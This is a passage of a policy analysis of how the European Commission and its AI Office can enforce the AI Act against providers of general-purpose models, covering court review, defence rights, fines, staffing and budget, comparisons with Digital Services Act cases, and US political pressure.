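A provider can challenge a decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, within about two months. The General Court can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to take it, made a legal error or broke an important procedural rule, such as the right to be heard. The provider can appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

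EU courts have traditionally given the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. In a case about a model's dangerous ability, the court would probably ask how the experts tested for it and whether they had considered other explanations for the results.

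Only acts with binding legal effects can be challenged in court. In competition cases, the Court's 1981 *IBM* ruling prevents a company from challenging the equivalent of preliminary findings before the final decision. A demand for access to a model is a decision, so a provider should be able to challenge it immediately. For requests under Article 91, the title "Simple request for information" may create a problem for the Commission. If these requests are binding, as the Act suggests, providers should be able to challenge them. If the Commission says that they cannot, it weakens its own claim that a provider has to answer.

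Challenging a decision in court does not suspend it. The company has to apply separately for suspension, and must show that it has a plausible case and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge also weighs the public interest. An application based on financial loss rarely succeeds, because the company can recover money later. The company would have a better argument against handing over its model's weights, because a judgment could not undo a leak. The Commission could weaken that argument by leaving the weights on the provider's own servers.

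A company that challenges a fine can usually postpone payment by providing a bank guarantee. An order to withdraw a model takes effect immediately unless a judge suspends it, and winning the case later might not help the company much if its customers have already moved to a rival.

The court has wider powers over fines than over other decisions. Article 101 gives it "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to its own judgment. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the court slightly raised BASF's fine in a vitamin cartel case. The court can only decide whether an order under Article 93 was lawful, so it cannot replace a recall with a milder measure.

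Full court review also partly answers the objection that the Commission acts as both prosecutor and judge. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement for Italian competition fines because independent courts could examine all aspects of the case. But review can take a very long time. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that fine only in October 2024.

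### How the safeguards compare with other EU laws

The Commission also imposes fines under competition law and the Digital Services Act.

| | AI Act, models | Digital Services Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 6% of turnover | 10% of turnover |
| Maximum fine for false information | The same | 1% | 1% |
| Maximum daily penalty | None stated | 5% of average daily turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
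| Shortest time to answer the Commission's case | 21 days | 14 days | Four weeks |
| Oral hearing on request | No | No | Yes |
| Full file | Outside advisers only | Outside advisers only | The company may read most of it itself |
| Time limit for fines on the main rules | Five years, at most ten with restarts | The same | The same |

Providers of AI models have more time to reply than online platforms but fewer rights than companies in competition cases. In a competition case, a hearing officer from outside the investigating team settles disputes about access to the file and chairs the oral hearing. The Implementing Regulation creates no such post, so a provider that wants another document has to ask the Commission, which is also bringing the case against it.

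The EU courts have given companies a limited right against self-incrimination, mainly in *Orkem* (1989), though the AI Act's articles on requests and fines do not mention it. The Commission can compel a company to state facts and produce existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but it cannot compel an answer that amounts to admitting the infringement. The Court based this limit on the rights of the defence, which also apply to cases under the AI Act.

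Under this rule, the AI Office could ask OpenAI for the network settings used in a test, the alerts its staff received and the names of those who let the test continue. OpenAI could probably refuse to answer a question such as "Why did you fail to take adequate precautions?", because answering directly would mean admitting the failure. The Commission can demand a company's own risk assessment, but it would have a weaker case for asking whether the company now accepts that the assessment was wrong.

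Article 55 creates a similar tension by obliging a provider to report incidents that may expose its own breach. The provider can give the facts and possible remedies without admitting that it broke the law. A broader right to silence would make the reporting duty nearly useless.

American companies may be unable to keep some legal advice from the AI Office. In competition cases, the EU courts protect letters between a company and an independent lawyer qualified in the EU if they concern the company's defence. The protection does not cover in-house lawyers, and the courts have not extended it to lawyers qualified only in the United States. If the same rule applies to AI Office investigations, the Office could demand a memo from one of these American lawyers on whether an incident needed reporting.

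### Thin safeguards or slow enforcement

The Commission's first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, suggests that the longer reply period and oral hearing that industry bodies want would add little time to proceedings. The case began in December 2023, and the Commission sent preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. Doubling a 21-day reply period would have lengthened the case by about 3%.

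An oral hearing would help most with technical evidence. Engineers could explain why a test gave a misleading result, and the Commission's experts could question them. The hearing need not take more than a day or two. The Commission can already invite a provider to meet the case team, but that is a weaker safeguard than a hearing before an independent official.

The restrictions on access to the file are harder to judge. A provider should not learn its competitors' secrets because it has been accused of an offence, and other companies would give the Commission less information if that could happen. Still, the Commission could let one or two of the provider's engineers see technical evidence that does not come from a competitor, such as the full logs of tests on the provider's own model. This would reduce the risk that a court annuls a fine because the provider could not answer a crucial point.

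Concerns about delay are also reasonable. The Commission had prepared for years to enforce the DSA, yet its investigation in the DSA case took much longer than the life of a typical AI model. Christoph argues that the early DSA cases mattered even though none led to a fine in the first year, because they showed platforms that the Commission was prepared to act. Opening a case and publishing findings can therefore change companies' behaviour before any fine.

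Concern about delay is mainly a reason to use other powers quickly. A fine punishes past conduct, and no realistic procedure could impose one in time to stop a dangerous model. Orders under Article 93 and interim measures are meant to stop such models, and urgency overrides the right to a hearing in those cases. Since public safety does not depend on a fast fine, the Commission could give providers a fuller hearing before imposing one.

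### The October draft for AI systems

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules that closely resemble the Implementing Regulation. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that they apply to AI systems rather than models. The AI Office now supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

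The Commission's draft implementing regulation on AI Office enforcement proceedings covers access to the file, business secrets and time limits. Only outside advisers would see the full file. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, but the total could not exceed ten years. The consultation on the draft ran until 9 November, and the Commission plans to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal treatment over time limits.

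The penalties for systems differ from those for models. *Article 75c*, one of the new provisions behind the draft, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment. It is uncertain whether such fines are allowed for models. The article also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. False information about a system, however, falls under the lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph said applies to model providers.

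An agent that breaks into another company's servers may be both a model and part of a finished product, so one incident could lead to separate cases under the rules for models and the rules for products. The same company could be fined up to €300 million for misleading the AI Office about the model and up to €100 million for misleading it about the product.

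## Whether the AI Office has the staff and backing to use its powers

Two cases over one incident would need two teams of lawyers and engineers, and it is uncertain whether the AI Office could staff both. In the first four months of its powers over model providers, the Commission sent requests for information but announced no evaluation, order or fine. Its officials describe this as the first stage of a deliberate approach. Critics suspect the AI Office lacks the people to go further, or that the Commission's leaders do not want it to.

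Some of the criticism comes from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party. After the summer's incidents, Axel Voss, one of the party's German members of the European Parliament, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### People and money

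The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people. All three figures probably describe the same unit, which may have had a few vacancies in July.

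The remaining hundred or so staff have many other tasks, including promoting the use of AI in Europe. The office as a whole has grown quickly. In December 2024, Voss wrote that it had about 85 people, about 30 of whom worked on carrying out the Act. By May 2025 it had 100 and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year, according to Euronews (2025). It has since reached that size, so if the safety unit is too small, that is mainly because the Commission planned a small one.

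The AI Office is hiring, but the new staff may add little to its supervision of general-purpose models. The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026). In November 2025 the office had sought 53 more staff to centralise enforcement and run a test environment for companies, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The 38 may be part of those 53, and if so, many of them will supervise finished AI systems rather than models.

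The office's budget is also modest. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) compares the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain initially gave its AI safety institute, about two and a half times as much.

Contractors can fill some of the gaps. In 2025 The EU AI Act Newsletter reported on an AI Office tender, worth about €9 million, for technical help. The tender covered risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as software for testing agents. Contractors can design and run tests, but officials still have to choose which model to test, defend the request for access and decide what action the results justify.

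Hiring has been difficult. Transformer reports that staff must be EU citizens and that the Commission feels pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small". The Commission told Euronews that EU institutions can employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but such appointments can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the American economist Fiona Scott Morton gave up a senior competition post at the Commission after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

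The AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser in May 2025, a year after the Commission announced the office's structure. The scientific panel can supply some of the missing expertise, but its members have other jobs, and national authorities can also ask for their help, as Marcelin notes.

### The case for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank founded in Switzerland, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, its report compared the AI Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead and found both inadequate. Christoph does not say how many people the report assigns to each task, so readers cannot check from his account how it reached the figure.

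AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts that contains the same number. To grow from 36 people to 160 in four years, the unit would need to add a net 31 people a year, almost as many as it has now.

The critics' worry is understandable because the unit has 36 officials, roughly one for each of the more than 30 companies that received requests in August. Suppose that evaluating one model takes eight officials four months. If the Commission tested a model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic at the same time, 20 officials would be left to read every other provider's answers, follow up incident reports and prepare legal cases. The unit could manage that for a while, but a third serious incident would force it to drop some of this work.

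More ambitious supervision would need still more people. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Placing four people at each of five companies would take 20 people, half of the unit's current staff.

AI Founders expects the small team to rely on complaints and be selective about its cases until it grows. The August requests partly contradict this, since the AI Office sent them to dozens of companies without waiting for complaints. But sending the same questions to every company takes far less work than checking the answers.

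### Britain's institute and the Digital Services Act team

Two other bodies give a sense of scale, although the figures come from different dates and cover different work.

| Body | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, unit for advanced models | 36 to just over 40 | 2026 |
| AI Office, total | More than 140 | 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 150 | December 2024 |
| Commission's Digital Services Act team | 202 (target) | End of 2025 |

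The British figure comes from Voss, who argued that Britain alone had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. He wanted the AI Office to have more than 200 people working on the Act during 2025. In 2025 the British institute put its budget at £66 million a year and said it had more than 100 technical staff.

The institute has no power to fine anyone or order changes, so it needs few lawyers and can devote most of its people to research and testing. The AI Office also has to run legal cases, so the gap in technical capacity is larger than the difference in staff numbers. Even without legal powers, the institute's expertise has persuaded companies to let it test models before release. They have a reason to cooperate with testers who may find a flaw that their own staff missed.

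The AI Office does not have to develop every evaluation method itself. According to Christoph, an international network whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan is working on shared ways to evaluate models. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies. Shared methods would save time, but the office would still need staff to run the tests and defend the results in court.

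The Digital Services Act team is a closer comparison because it also belongs to the Commission and investigates large technology companies. It has a target of 202 full-time posts (European Commission, *Answer for question E-001868/25*, 2025). Large platforms pay an annual fee to cover the cost of their supervision. The AI Act's rules on models include no such fee, so the safety unit has to compete for money with the Commission's other priorities.

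### The work that the Digital Omnibus added

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises AI systems built on their provider's own model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines (services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). These new powers applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, so the office took them on the same day as its powers over providers of general-purpose AI models.

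Supervising an AI system raises different questions from supervising a model. Officials might ask whether a model with systemic risk can help someone build a weapon. With a system such as a chatbot, they might ask whether it tells users that they are talking to a machine, or whether a company has adapted it to rank job applicants. Much of the work on systems will come later, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

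During the negotiations, member states backed inspections with access to companies' "premises, documents, employees and data", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Unlike requests to model providers, these inspections need trained teams that can travel at short notice. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, according to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus.

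Giving these tasks to the same office makes sense because officials who have studied a model's documentation will understand the chatbot built on it sooner than a national authority starting from nothing, and a complaint about the chatbot may reveal a fault in the model. Moving the work to Brussels also means that twenty-seven authorities don't have to compete for the same few experts. According to Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing experts to technology companies, and said enforcers needed "some real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them".

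But the benefit depends on the AI Office getting enough staff for both jobs. Otherwise, complaints about products used by millions of people could easily take staff away from slower work on dangerous capabilities that few users will ever see.

The responsibilities overlap for ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. The Digital Services Act team therefore supervises the service, while the AI Office supervises the model and the AI system. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at Interface, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of rating risks. This would let the AI Office draw on a larger team without hiring anyone.

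### How long the Digital Services Act cases took

The Commission's case against X, formerly Twitter, led to the first fine under the Digital Services Act, and its timeline is a rough guide to how long enforcement takes.

| Step | X, Digital Services Act | Model providers, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties or powers take effect | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First request for information | 12 October 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
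| Commission opens proceedings | 18 December 2023 | None announced by early December 2026 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 (€120 million) | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers began, whereas the Commission took seven weeks to send one to X. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X 67 days after that request, and the AI Office has already taken longer since its first requests. The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are a fairer starting point because they concerned specific incidents. Counting from those, a case opened in December or January would roughly match the pace of the case against X.

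The later stages were much slower. In June 2024 the European Commission's envoy to the American technology industry said investigations under the Digital Services Act would finish within months. The Commission fined X almost eighteen months later. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long as the X case from first request to fine, it would end around December 2028.

The team also obtained quicker results without a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them two days later. It then promised to withdraw them permanently, and in August, 105 days after the case began, the Commission made that promise binding. Article 93 also allows binding commitments, and a provider could probably agree to safer testing just as fast.

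The fine on X is a limited precedent. It concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Outsiders could see much of the evidence, whereas showing that a model has a dangerous ability may take weeks of testing. The Commission left the harder questions about illegal content on X for later. Christoph notes that the Digital Services Act team also had a larger staff and direct experience of enforcing competition law.

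Christoph thinks opening cases got platforms' attention. The lasting effect is less clear. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) cites research that used AI to classify posts from 2023 and 2024 and found no overall decline in harmful content after the law took effect. It argues that platforms respond to public scrutiny and slip back when it fades. A first case against an AI company may therefore achieve little unless the AI Office has the staff to keep checking afterwards.

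### Independence and American pressure

The AI Office has no legal independence from the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements, supports European industry and wants companies to invest in AI. The full college of commissioners would normally decide on a large fine, so those responsible for trade and industry could influence its size and timing. A separate agency would be better protected from such influence, but it would have to recruit its own staff and might have less weight in a dispute with a foreign government.

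National enforcement would not avoid the problem. Zenner warned that even wealthy member states might hesitate to act against AI companies they were investing in.

The Commission's roles already conflict. Soares reports that in September von der Leyen said she would bring together the leading AI companies to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Her officials were already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. The companies' help with a voluntary slowdown could be valuable, and the Commission might be reluctant to risk it by fining them.

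The United States is putting strong public pressure on the EU over its digital rules. In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in those rules. After the EU fined X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. President Trump calls the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival a "hoax", and his government opposes international regulation of AI. It can also directly affect Europe's access to American models, as the export directive against Anthropic showed in June 2026.

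The best evidence that this pressure changed a Commission decision comes from a competition case. Reuters reported that in September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine on Google over its advertising business after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. A few days later, it fined Google €2.95 billion. Trade concerns apparently delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

Evidence about the AI Act is weaker. The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed its implementation, and that von der Leyen and her commissioners were undecided about whether to regulate more, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The Commission said it was delaying the high-risk rules because technical standards were not ready. Many European companies had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to tell how much influence the Americans had. There is no public evidence that Washington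 has stopped the AI Office from acting against a model provider.

The Commission has also continued to act against American companies. In the last week of July 2026, when Trump's objections were well known, it imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, the Associated Press reported. In the autumn, Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its AI rules and seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. In November, civil society organisations urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk.

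### Choice or lack of means

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules for advanced models. Virkkunen answered with the staff figures above and added that ENISA was supporting the Commission's work. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told members of the Parliament what the office could do from August, including restricting a model "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Neither answer shows how many evaluations the office could run at once.

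The record so far points to choice more than to a shortage of staff. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently received formal requests only in October, because the Commission preferred to keep talking to them. Staffing does not explain the timing, since a few officials can draft a formal request in days and the AI Office had already written to more than 30 companies in August.

Staff numbers will matter more in the next stage. The present unit can probably handle one or two serious cases, especially with help from contractors and ENISA, but it looks too small to investigate both companies while closely supervising all the others. If the Commission finds the October replies inadequate and still does not test a model, it will be harder to explain this as deliberate caution.

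A completed evaluation would be the clearest test of the office's expertise, particularly if it found something the provider's own tests had missed. A report that largely repeated the provider's results would be less reassuring, although the model might be as safe as the provider said.

A contested order would also test the Commission's political backing. If a large American provider refused to comply, the Commission would have to fine it, defend the decision in court and accept the risk of retaliation. A settlement would be harder to interpret, because the company might have offered a real improvement or the Commission might have wanted to avoid a confrontation. Published commitments with deadlines and outside checks would help the public judge which explanation was right.
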